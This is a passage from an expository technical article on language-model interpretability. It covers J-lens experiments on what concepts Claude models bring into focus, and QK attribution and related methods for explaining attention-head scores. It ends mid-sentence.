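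Comparing the ignore instruction with no instruction makes it look more counterproductive than it is. In a follow-up, Gurnee and colleagues added prompts that mention the concept without saying what to do with it. For the tasks with categories and arithmetic, a bare mention was enough to bring the concept into focus on most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. "Do not think about X" produced about the same rate as a bare mention, while the ignore instruction produced a much lower rate in every model they tested. The ignore result is therefore better evidence of control than the citrus example, where the words "citrus fruits" in the prompt may have caused most of the effect.

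The test was also lenient, since a trial counted as a success if the concept ranked first at any layer and any copied token. On the counting task, the share of top-ranked numbers that were correct varied from 14% to 56% in Claude Opus 4.5, depending on the instruction's wording.

An instruction of this kind seems to change only a small part of the vector. In one test, the model read JavaScript code after being told to imagine that it was Python. Gurnee and colleagues measured the J-lens score of "python" and the output of a linear probe that distinguishes real Python from JavaScript, after removing the probe's J-space component. They did the same for tense, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 texts for each property. The instruction typically raised the J-lens score by several standard deviations but left the probe's output within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Texts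 that actually had the property moved the probe's output by three to six standard deviations. The model can thus focus on "python" while the rest of the vector still represents the code as JavaScript.

Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the J-lens work, had already studied deliberate control in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He asked Claude models to write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". He then measured how closely the vectors at the sentence's tokens matched a concept vector for that word. The match was closer when the instruction was to think about the word, but it was above the baseline under both instructions. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. These results are useful support because they do not depend on the J-lens. However, the models may not have suppressed anything,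 since the later tests suggest that mentioning a word has an effect that "think about X" increases a little and "don't think about X" does not reduce.

Anthropic ran both sets of experiments on its own models. The tests on Qwen by Nanda and his colleagues, described above, covered intermediate concepts and naming an item, so they don't show whether instructions have the same effect on an open-weight model. Anthropic has released code for the J-lens and, with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, an online demo for open-weight models, so other groups could try the citrus experiment fairly easily.

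### The question that comes before a passage

A question can bring a concept into focus without naming it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same short passage after each of two questions and applied the J-lens at every token of the passage. One question asked for the next word, which the model can get right only if it is sensitive to the text's grammar or style. The other asked it to name the relevant property. The question had to come first because attention heads cannot draw on later tokens, and so a question at the end could not have changed the passage's vectors.

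In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" did not appear in the readouts. When asked for the next word's part of speech, the model answered correctly, and words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions. Likewise, "past" appeared only when the question asked when the events took place. Four more passages, which tested British or American spelling, register, grammatical number and tone, showed the same pattern. The predicted words fitted the passage in every case, so the model had the information under both questions.

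Six passages serve more to demonstrate the effect than to measure it. A possible confound is that a question containing "part of speech" brings up grammatical terms in general, much as a bare mention does. It would help to know how often wrong labels, such as "noun", also appeared.

One test used eleven passages to study line length. To continue text with line breaks at a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has used in the line. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place, yet numbers were essentially absent from the readouts. When the prompt asked for the number of characters, numbers came into focus. In one passage they appeared at 20 positions, and the model answered "46". They appeared at still more positions when the prompt asked only for the first letter of the number, although the model then answered "F" and never wrote a number. So a property can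 come into focus when the model needs it for a further step, even if the model doesn't have to state that property.

### New words, and how many stay in focus

Focus also changes as the text moves on. To see how quickly, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and applied the J-lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the J-lens's top 25 in at least one middle layer.

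In lists of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far were present at any comma, counting across all layers. This number stayed the same as the list went on, with older words dropping out as new ones arrived. In a single layer, 79% of the way through the model, only one or two words were present at a time.

In lists from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words were present in the readout once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The count can be this high because it pools many layers, each with its own top 25. Since the model can't have been remembering words it had not seen, Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it was representing the category, which shows up as the many words that belong to it.

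The lists also show that a change of category does more to remove a concept from focus than the number of tokens that have passed. After eight animals, a single colour made colour words dominate the readout. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each from a different category, a category's words stayed in the readout throughout their block and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. Within a block, individual words remained in the readout long after the model had read them.

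After a word drops out of focus, attention heads can still retrieve information from the position where it appeared, so the current position does not have to carry that information. Gurnee and colleagues think that focus in a language model may therefore change more abruptly from one token to the next than the contents of a person's mind do from one moment to the next.

Some pairs of concepts compete for a model's focus more than others. In a variant of the copying experiment, the prompt told the model to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals. At tokens where one of the two was in the top ten, the other was too 46% of the time. This was close to the 53% in a control that took the two readouts from separate prompts, so neither concept seemed to displace the other. When the model had to think of citrus fruits and also evaluate 3² − 2, the two shared a token only 9% of the time,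 against 29% in the control. In one example, the fruit appeared at the token "ook" and the answer at "on". The answer reached the top five somewhere in the sentence in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when arithmetic was the only task. Any limit on focus therefore depends on what the model is doing and is poorly described as a fixed number of slots.

### Ambiguous input

What happens when the input points to two concepts at once? Gurnee and colleagues created an artificial case by blending the names of two countries. In a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, they replaced the country's starting vector with a mixture:

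blend = (1 − α) × (vector for country B) + α × (vector for country A)

They increased α from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and recorded the residual stream at that position in every layer. To see which country the model was representing, they measured how far each vector lay along the line from the one for pure B to the one for pure A. If h_α is the vector that results from blend α at a given layer, this amounts to

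share = (h_α − h₀) · (h₁ − h₀) / |h₁ − h₀|²

which is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. The measure doesn't use the J-lens. In early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α, so the vector was about as mixed as the input. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near 0 or near 1 and switched sharply from one to the other at some value of α.

At the most ambiguous blend, an average share of 0.5 could mean that every sentence gave 0.5, or that half gave 0 and half gave 1. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked at the sentences individually. In early layers, most were near 0.5. By about halfway through the model, the J-space component was near 0 or 1 in most sentences, while the rest of the vector was still often in between. The rest of the vector split the same way a little deeper in the model. The same blend could therefore become one country in one sentence and the other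 country in another.

J-lens readouts also start to make sense at roughly 38% depth, which is some evidence that the change there is real and not just an effect of the lens. But the transition is spread over a range of depths, with most of the sharpening between about 21% and 42% of the way through the model. It also isn't confined to the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Janiak and colleagues, who found sharp boundaries of this kind in the middle layers when they gradually changed one input into another. Settling on one reading may therefore be a general property of those layers.

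It is also unclear how far the experiment's results apply to ordinary ambiguity. No real text contains a token that is half one country and half another. When a model reads an ambiguous word such as "bank", it has to work out the meaning from the context.

### Training

The same text can bring different concepts into focus in two versions of the same model. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to reply as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues gave both versions a message from a user who had taken Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, and wrote that "all my pain is gone". The dose was either a standard 1,000 mg or a dangerous overdose of 8,000 mg.

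At the word "is", before the user had asked for anything, the J-lens's top words in the post-trained model included "safely" and "safe" for the lower dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. In the base model, the top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

In these comparisons, the two versions gave similar replies, so the base model did not simply lack the relevant knowledge. They differed in when the concepts came into focus. Three small sets of prompts gave the same result. In nine prompts the user mentioned a bereavement, in ten the user described something hazardous, such as sanding old paint without a respirator, and in seven the user asked the model to choose an item but not reveal it yet. Words for the assistant's reaction, or for the item it would later name, tended to reach the top of the readout during the user's message in the post-trained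 model, but usually only after the reply had begun in the base model.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a base model's vectors at positions in the user's message mostly represent what the user might say next, because the model has to predict the user's next word. A post-trained model no longer has to do this, so training can use those positions to prepare the reply. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it directly, and the researchers chose the reaction words by hand.

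Post-training also changed what came into focus when the prompt told the model not to think about a concept. In a test with 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the forbidden concept reached the top five in nearly every trial, both before and after post-training. In the post-trained model, "damn" also reached the top five in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% in the base model. Neither kind of word ever appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the model noticed its own failure, because they have not shown that the words result from the failure itself and not just from the instruction.

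Training can shift a model's focus in a situation without changing what the model says there. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it only on the answer. Afterwards, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more active in the J-lens readouts on test prompts without such a question.

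### Comparison with conscious access in people

Many of these experiments test predictions from global workspace theory, which comes from brain research. The theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes side by side, and that a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a workspace that all of them can use. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, assess how well the J-space fits this description. They wrote the commentary at Anthropic's invitation.

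The researchers find that the model closely resembles people in several respects. For example, information that normally serves an automatic process in people can become available for report when a task requires it, and the researchers see the same thing in the tests where a question brought "adjective" or the length of a line into the model's focus.

Dehaene and Naccache's main reservation concerns what the theory calls ignition. When a person becomes aware of a faint stimulus, brain activity rises suddenly after about 250 milliseconds and spreads widely. Otherwise, it soon dies away. They wrote at first that the J-space results did not establish anything like this, and they proposed tests with ambiguous stimuli and with two tasks at once. Anthropic's team then added analyses partly in response, including the one with blended country names. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the new results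 point to a system with limited capacity, but consider it unclear whether its limits resemble human ones. Their caution seems right, because a person busy with one task may fail to see someone in a gorilla costume walk past, whereas Sonnet 4.5 could hold citrus fruits and farm animals in focus together with hardly any interference.

They had also thought that 25 or so J-lens vectors active at once was a lot, since most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. The word lists partly resolve this, because they suggest only one or two separate ideas per layer.

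The brain also differs from a transformer in having loops between regions, which can keep a thought going without new input. A transformer passes each token through its layers once, although its sequence of layers and the text it writes for itself may partly make up for the lack of loops. Its attention heads have equal access to all earlier tokens in a text, so Dehaene and Naccache expect its sense of time to be very different from a person's.

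Experiments by Gurnee and colleagues show that an instruction, a question or a new category can change a model's focus, but not which attention heads make the change or why those heads attend where they do. The researchers have not identified the mechanism that brings a concept into the J-space. They do not claim that language models reproduce the whole architecture the theory describes, and they take no position on whether a model has experiences.

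## Explaining an attention score by pairs of features

When a question or an instruction brings a concept into focus at a later token, attention heads must have carried some information there. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues say their biggest remaining question is why models attend where they do. In their example, a model answering a multiple-choice question has to attend to one of the answers, and all the interesting logic is in that choice.

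An attention score is a single number that can be split exactly into contributions from pairs of features, with one feature from each of the two positions. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 Small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. Kamath and colleagues developed the idea into QK attribution and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model.

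### From two vectors to a table of pairs

Let x be the residual stream vector at the attending position, and y the vector at a position it could attend to. The head multiplies x by its query matrix W_Q and y by its key matrix W_K, so the score is

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) / √d = xᵀ M y, with M = W_Qᵀ W_K / √d

Training sets M, which then stays the same for every text. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in x when y is fixed and linear in y when x is fixed. So if x is the sum of two vectors, the score is the sum of the scores each vector would give separately, and the same is true for y. When x and y are both sums, the score expands the same way that (2 + 3)(4 + 5) expands to 2·4 + 2·5 + 3·4 + 3·5.

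An SAE supplies the sums:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + e

y = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + b + e′

Each d is the direction of one feature, and f and g are that feature's activities at the two positions. The offset b, which Kamath and colleagues call the bias, is the same everywhere. The errors e and e′ are whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Putting both sums into the formula for the score gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ M dⱼ) + terms containing b + terms containing e or e′

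Each term in the double sum pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature. The part in brackets measures how well the head matches the two features and depends only on the model's weights, while the activities f and g depend on the text. QK attribution computes all of these terms and lists them by size. The terms add up to the score whichever features the SAE has found, so a correct total is not evidence that the features are named correctly, and that evidence has to come from interventions.

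*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses SAEs with 24,576 features for GPT-2 Small, which allows about 604 million pairs of features. To characterise a feature in a head's output, the paper takes the 100 key features that would contribute most to it and the 100 query features that best match each of those, then selects a few of the resulting 10,000 pairs. On a single text, there are far fewer pairs to consider, because a pair contributes only if both of its features are active. If each position has 50 active features, there are 2,500 pairs to rank for each attention score.

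Before the head, many models rescale the residual stream vector by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so the effect of one feature depends on the others. Kamath and colleagues replace this step with a linear approximation. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, rescale each feature as if it were alone. They compared the resulting scores with unscaled ones for 128 heads in Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model, and found an average rank correlation of at least 0.90. Rescaling features one at a time seems to keep the scores in roughly the right order, but this check doesn't show that their sizes are right.

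### A worked example

Suppose an SAE finds two active features at "he" in the sentence "Priya thanked Daniel because he had covered her shift": "masculine pronoun" with an activity of 2 and "reason for thanks" with an activity of 1. At "Daniel" it finds "man's name" at 1.5 and "person thanked" at 2. If an attention head's match between "masculine pronoun" and "man's name" is 0.8, that pair contributes 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the head's attention score from "he" to "Daniel". The table gives the contributions of all the pairs. All the numbers are invented.

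| At "he" (query side) | "Man's name" at "Daniel" | "Person thanked" at "Daniel" | Bias at "Daniel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Masculine pronoun" | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "Reason for thanks" | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Bias | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The entries add up to 4.1. If the error terms contribute −0.1, the score is 4.0. The head attends to "Daniel" mainly because a masculine pronoun matches a man's name, and also because someone who is thanked is likely to be mentioned in the reason for the thanks.

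Attention weights also depend on the scores of the other positions. Suppose "Priya" scores 1.0 and everything else scores too low to matter. The exponentials of 4 and 1 are 54.6 and 2.7, so "Daniel" gets a weight of 0.95 and "Priya" 0.05. Removing "person thanked" from the key at "Daniel" removes its whole column, which totals 1.4. The score for "Daniel" then falls to 2.6 and its weight to 0.83.

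If "Priya" had scored 3.0, the weight on "Daniel" would have been 0.73, and the same removal would have lowered it to 0.40. The table for "Daniel" is identical in both cases, but removing the feature lowers the weight by 0.12 in the original case and by 0.33 in this one.

The bias column has no effect on the weights, leaving aside rescaling and the way the model encodes position. The key-side bias is the same vector at every position, so its 0.3 is also part of the score for "Priya". The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 3.7 and 0.7 give the same weights as 4.0 and 1.0. The bias row does affect the weights, because it pairs the query-side bias with the key's features and so raises the scores of some keys relative to others, regardless of the token the head attends from.

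For the same reason, the sign of a score means little by itself. Liu and Deng found that the average scores between features were negative in almost every layer of Llama 3.1 8B but strongly positive in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B. The attention weights in Llama's heads still add up to one despite the negative averages.

### Copying a name

In the Aunt Sally text described earlier, some heads copy information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", and later heads at the second "Aunt" use it to find the name. These later heads are induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. QK attribution also shows that the heads at "Sally" attend to "Aunt" because they match features for a first name on the query side with features for a title, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side.

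To test whether the later heads need the copied information, Kamath and colleagues picked the heads that contributed most to copying "Sally", about 3 to 10% of all heads. They scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" up or down, but only where these heads compute their scores. When they removed the features, the model stopped copying and predicted generic names for an aunt. The intervention isolates the effect on attention scores because it changes the keys but not the values. "Sally" was still available to copy, but the heads no longer attended to it.

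They needed so many heads partly because other heads compensate. When one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start. When the attention weights of all other heads were held fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough for the same effect. So a head may normally help produce an effect even if switching it off alone changes nothing.

Ge and colleagues had found the same kind of match in GPT-2 Small. Their text mentions "WebM" twice, and the model has to predict the "M" after the second "Web". An induction head attends to the first "M", and the largest contributions to its score come from "Web" features on the query side and features for "the previous token is Web" on the key side. This result makes the account of Aunt Sally more believable because it comes from another research group and a much smaller model.

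Several matches can contribute to one score without depending on each other. A similar text about Aunt Mary Sue breaks off after "Aunt Mary", and Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side match features for "the token after Mary" on the key side. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle appear on both sides and match each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt or uncle, contribute little. Kamath and colleagues report attributions for this text but no interventions.

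The weak cross terms show that the head compares more than one property at a time. If it measured one property of the query and one of the key and multiplied them, each entry in the table would be a number for its row times a number for its column. A table like that with two large entries on the diagonal would also have large entries off it. A table with a strong diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere therefore needs at least two separate comparisons, which means a matrix of rank at least 2. Kamath and colleagues add that even this is a drastic simplification, because, for example, the query-side bias also matches general features for names.

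In earlier work at Anthropic, Jermyn and colleagues trained new query and key features for a head and allowed each query feature to interact with just one key feature. With one number per feature, they struggled to reproduce the head's attention weights closely while using few features at a time. In almost all variations, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. The team suspected that no reasonable number of such pairs would be enough. QK attribution avoids this difficulty by letting every query feature pair with every key feature, but the resulting list is much longer.

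### Opposites and multiple-choice answers

When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), it answers "grand" (big). An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. In the graph for this prompt, features for "small" lead to features for "large". Anthropic's earlier graphs took the attention weights as given, so they couldn't show why one led to the other. Kamath and colleagues traced this step to a limited set of attention heads. Features for "opposite" on the query side and features for adjectives on the key side both contribute to these heads' attention scores.

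When the team inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, "grand" became much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" itself and French words with a similar meaning, such as "faible". Inhibiting the adjective features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. These results fit the hypothesis that the heads invert a meaning as they copy it. If the heads no longer attend to "petit", its meaning presumably reaches the output by other routes, without being inverted.

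*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examines a similar case, where the model has to produce "small" as the opposite of "large". The model was trained further to make its attention sparse. Five key–query pairs in late layers carry 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer. The paper describes this as agreeing with the work on Claude. Both studies do find that a few heads are responsible and that their scores can be traced to features. But in the sparse model the "opposite" features mainly influence the keys, whereas Kamath and colleagues intervened on "opposite" features in the queries, so the two models may not find the word in the same way.

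In the multiple-choice case, the model is asked when World War II ended, with the options 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C), and it answers "B". The older attribution graph shows only that the "B" in the answer came from the "B" in the list. With QK attribution, Kamath and colleagues found that "correct answer" features on the key side make the heads attend to the tokens of option B. These features match both the query-side bias and features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads thus generally tend to attend to correct answers, and this tendency becomes stronger when the model has to choose one.

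In one intervention, the team suppressed the "correct answer" features in the keys at the tokens of option B. In two others, they also added these features at the tokens of option A or option C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism. This is the clearest case of a head attending to a position because of an abstract property of its content, since that property can't be inferred from the token "1945" alone.

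### The yellow banana and the red one

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model retrieves the color of bananas and compares it with the color in the question, which is how one would expect it to answer.

Working backwards from the answers, they found that "Yes" depended on a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" on one for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from the token "banana", with no difference in that input that would explain the opposite answers, but different attention heads carried it. The concordance heads attended from the color to "banana" when the color was yellow, and the discordance heads did so when it was red.

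In the concordance heads, the pair of "yellow" on the query side and "banana" on the key side raises the attention score, and the pair of "red" and "banana" lowers it. In the discordance heads, these effects are reversed. The heads compare the color with the object as they compute the score, so the model doesn't have to represent the correct color first. Concordance heads then output a signal that the property is plausible when the two match, and discordance heads output a signal that the statement is discordant when they don't.

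The team intervened on the yellow prompt by changing only the query side of these heads, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate strengths. Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer, and combining several heads strengthened the effect. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one discordance head is enough to reject it.

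The same heads seem to check arithmetic. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" if 6 replaces 5. At "23", a feature for numbers that are 5 apart raises the concordance heads' scores when paired with the "5" and lowers them when paired with a "6". Again, the team saw no clear sign that the model works out the sum first. It appears to recognise that 18 and 23 are 5 apart and to compare the other number with that difference.

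The eigenvalues of each head's matrix M also support this account, without using SAE features. An eigenvector of M is a direction v that M only scales, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. If a query and a key both contain v, this adds λ|v|² to the score, so sharing v raises the score when λ is positive and lowers it when λ is negative. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K were mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads.

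A heatmap would show a bright cell from the color to "banana" in both prompts, in different heads. It wouldn't show that one head attends to "banana" because the color fits and the other because it doesn't.

### The same heads on other texts

Each of these cases describes what a head does on one prompt, and Kamath and colleagues don't generally expect a head to keep the same role on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows a head's behaviour across many texts and computes QK attributions for any two positions. The tool uses a dictionary of 10 million features, and the paper applies it mostly to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

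The method worked smoothly in some cases. In one, a head attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream", although there is no earlier "gleam" for it to copy from. QK attribution shows that a feature for the vowel sound on the query side matches a feature for a line break after that sound on the key side. The head works like the heads in the Aunt Sally text, but it matches a rhyme instead of a word.

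None of the texts that most activated the head from the multiple-choice question were themselves multiple-choice questions. The head also attends to the relevant content when the model classifies the sentiment of a text or continues a dialogue between two speakers. Each task involves different features, which never pair across tasks, but the pattern is the same. Key-side features mark some content as relevant, and query-side features indicate that the model is about to produce content of that kind. Luger and colleagues found that several "relevant content" features are almost at right angles in the residual stream, yet the head's key matrix maps them close together. Their best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced because they looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

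Attributions can also suggest a rule that is wrong. Haiku's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into "1" and three more digits, and one head attends from those digits back to the "1". The attributions match a feature for the particular digits with a feature for the token "1", so the rule seems to cover every year in the range. But when Luger and colleagues tried the years one by one in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a cut-off that no single attribution had indicated. An attribution explains the score on one text, so researchers have to test whether the same explanation holds for others.

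In a text about a trip to Zambia that also mentions Ivory Coast, a head attends from "Ivory" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The tokens alone don't explain this. Luger and colleagues found that the pair of features that adds most to the score consists of an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". The Zambia feature was active at "a" because an earlier head had copied it there from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit.

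Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places. The weight fell to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with Lusaka, its capital. The median for the 51 other African countries was 0.27. The head evidently responds to a country that doesn't match the rest of the text. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one city was actually foreign, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city 98% of the time. But the median of 0.27 is far below the 0.87 for "Ivory", so a mismatch with Zambia explains only part of why the head attends so strongly from that word. Luger and colleagues describe the head as only partially understood.

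Most of this evidence still comes from Anthropic's own models and staff. Luger and colleagues have released the interface's code and a demo for Gemma 3 1B, an open-weight model, which should make outside tests easier. A separate line of work makes attention easier to interpret. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which trained replacement units represent the attention layers. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed these units. According to Luger and colleagues, the scores inside them are still complicated comparisons that someone has to interpret.

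### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains scores but leaves out the competition between positions, which made a large difference in the example with Priya and Daniel. Kamath and colleagues do compute attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects, so someone has to look through the tables by hand.

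Explaining one score at a time could hide whole rules. A head might attend to one kind of token if the text contains it and to another kind otherwise. It would only need to score the first kind higher. On a text without the first kind, the attribution for the second would look like a complete explanation, although the head would have ignored that token if the first kind had been present. Nobody knows how often heads use such rules. Luger and colleagues note that their analysis would miss them, because it has so far covered only one pair of positions at a time.

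Liu and Deng account for competition between keys in a simplified way. They treat each feature in the dictionary as if it were the only one at its position, and calculate how a query with one feature would divide its attention among keys for all the others. In this calculation, some features are query specialists, which give more than 95% of their attention to ten targets. Others are key hubs, which receive on average more than 25% of the attention of the ten queries that attend to them most.

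They then removed these features while Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models processed real texts. Each test compared the effect with that of removing an ordinary feature of similar size, active at the same position. Across the sets of tests, removing the query specialist had the larger effect on attention in 93 to 100% of pairs, and removing the key hub did in 88 to 98%. This is good independent evidence that single features can change where a head attends. It is weaker evidence about how positions within a sentence compete for attention, since each position contains many features at once and competes only with others in that sentence.

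### Position, biases and errors

Part of an attention score can depend on the tokens' positions, and features may not capture that part. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector at the start. In such a model, each side of the score is a sum of content and position. *Geometry without Position?* (2026), a study of how image models use position, multiplies out the two sums to get four terms. One compares content with content, two compare content with position, and one compares the two positions. To account for position, Ge and colleagues include the position vector as a separate term in the sum, alongside the features.

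Many recent language models instead use rotary encoding, which adds no position vector, as *Geometry without Position?* notes. It takes the numbers in a query or key two at a time and rotates each pair of numbers by an angle that grows with the token's position. Suppose two numbers in the query and the corresponding two in the key would contribute 1 to the score without rotation. At a distance of Δ tokens, they contribute cos(ωΔ), where ω is the rotation per token. At a distance of three tokens, the contribution is −0.99 if ω is 1 radian and almost exactly 1 if ω is 0.01 radians.

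The fixed matrix M therefore becomes a different matrix for each distance, and the same two features can raise the score at one distance and lower it at another. Even the key-side bias no longer drops out of the weights, because it contributes differently at different distances. In an experiment described in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), the researchers chose how each feature depended on position. The trained model placed the features that didn't depend on position in the slowly rotating parts of the query and key, where distance matters least. If large models do the same, a table of pairs that ignores distance could be fairly accurate for such features. The paper doesn't establish this for the heads discussed here.

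Kamath and colleagues believe that QK attribution can handle all the common position encodings, but they left position out of their case studies. This makes little difference in the Aunt Sally text, which mentions only one aunt. If a text mentioned several, the model would probably have to find the most recent one, and the features for names of aunts would not be enough to identify it.

Bias terms belong to the exact sum, but they explain less than a pair of features does. Ge and colleagues studied a head in GPT-2 Small that attends to square brackets from whatever token comes next. Most of the attention score comes from the query-side bias, which matches the bracket features in the keys. This attribution is correct, but it identifies no reason in the current token, because the head attends to brackets regardless of what that token is.

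Nobody can say what the error terms represent. The error at each position also multiplies every term at the other, so a poor reconstruction at one position affects the whole table. In the multiple-choice case, Kamath and colleagues tried to trace the origin of the "correct answer" features at "1945". They found that features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for the end of World War II in the question both contributed, but beyond that, error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens. They can therefore explain how the model finds the option it represents as correct, but not how it uses its knowledge of history to represent that option as correct.

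The table also depends on the SAE. A larger dictionary might split "man's name" into a feature for each common name, and one large entry would become many small ones that add up to the same total. Lee and colleagues avoid this dependence by looking for what queries and keys have in common without training an SAE.

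## Other ways to find what a query and a key match on

QK attribution can describe a match only using features an SAE has already learned. Other methods start from a property the researcher picks, from the attention head's weights, from a sparser version of the attention layer, or from the head's behaviour on many texts.

### Comparing matching and non-matching keys

Lee and colleagues isolate the part of a head's queries and keys that deals with one chosen property. For each query q, they take one key that matches it on the property, k₊, and one that doesn't, k₋, and keep everything else the same. Multiplying every number in a query by every number in a key gives a square table, written qkᵀ. They average these tables over many examples and subtract:

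ΔC = E[q k₊ᵀ] − E[q k₋ᵀ]

ΔC is called the contrastive covariance. Suppose queries and keys have just two numbers. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for anything else, and the second is 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars. All the queries are for fruit, half of them plural and half singular. The key's second number is the same for k₊ and k₋, so its effect cancels in the subtraction. The query's second number averages to zero. The only nonzero entry in ΔC is therefore a 2, which pairs the query's first number with the key's first number, where this head compares categories.

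In a real head, the property can lie along any direction, so Lee and colleagues apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to ΔC. SVD writes a matrix as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, where u is a direction on the query side, v is a direction on the key side, and σ, the singular value, is the strength of the link between them. The u's are at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. The number of terms needed is the rank of the matrix. Lee and colleagues keep enough terms to account for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values.

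They tested the method on small attention heads whose task they had designed. A head received 16 vectors, each containing one of ten labels and two hidden codes made of +1s and −1s. Another vector contained the two codes from one of these 16, and the head had to attend to the matching vector and output its label. When the head had enough dimensions for both codes, the method correctly found the length of each code. For a code of length three, the queries and keys clustered at the eight corners of a cube. Swapping the coordinates for both codes between two keys moved all of the attention from the correct vector to the other one, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size moved much less of it.

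When the codes together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head compressed them into a shared space, and the method got the codes' lengths wrong. Even when the head had enough dimensions, it represented each +1 or −1 as a separate property, although the researchers had defined the whole code as one property. The method finds the unit the researcher asked about, even if the head uses a different one.

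In Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues studied filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. They used 2,000 prompts and five categories: fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. ΔC had rank 1 for each category, but this may be largely due to the experiment's design. Prompts that ask for fruit produce similar queries. If those queries were identical, ΔC would be the shared query times the difference between two average keys, which has rank 1 whatever the head does.

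The interventions are better evidence. The team took the keys of a fruit and an animal and swapped their components in the space spanned by the five category directions. This moved attention from one to the other, far more than the same swap with five random directions did. Some of the attention did not move, so these heads also compare something else.

The method also separates two ways of finding the right item in a list of pairs. Each prompt put nine objects in nine boxes (such as the jam in box Z) and asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. Earlier research found that models can use the order of the pairs (the jam came second, so the answer is the second box) or the word "jam" itself. Lee and colleagues looked at nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. Order usually took up two or three dimensions of the query and key, while the word took up nine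 or ten. Swapping either component between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

Because the score is linear in the query, it can be split into a part for order, a part for the word and a remainder. In one example, the order part added to the score of box B and the word part added to the score of box A, though both boxes were wrong. These errors are hard to see in the final attention weights. However, if the subspaces for order and the word overlap, the split depends on which one the researcher removes first.

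### Singular vectors of the head's own matrix

Contrastive covariance cannot find a property that nobody thought to test. One way around this is to apply SVD to the head's matrix M, which contains everything the head can compare. The score between the vectors x and y becomes

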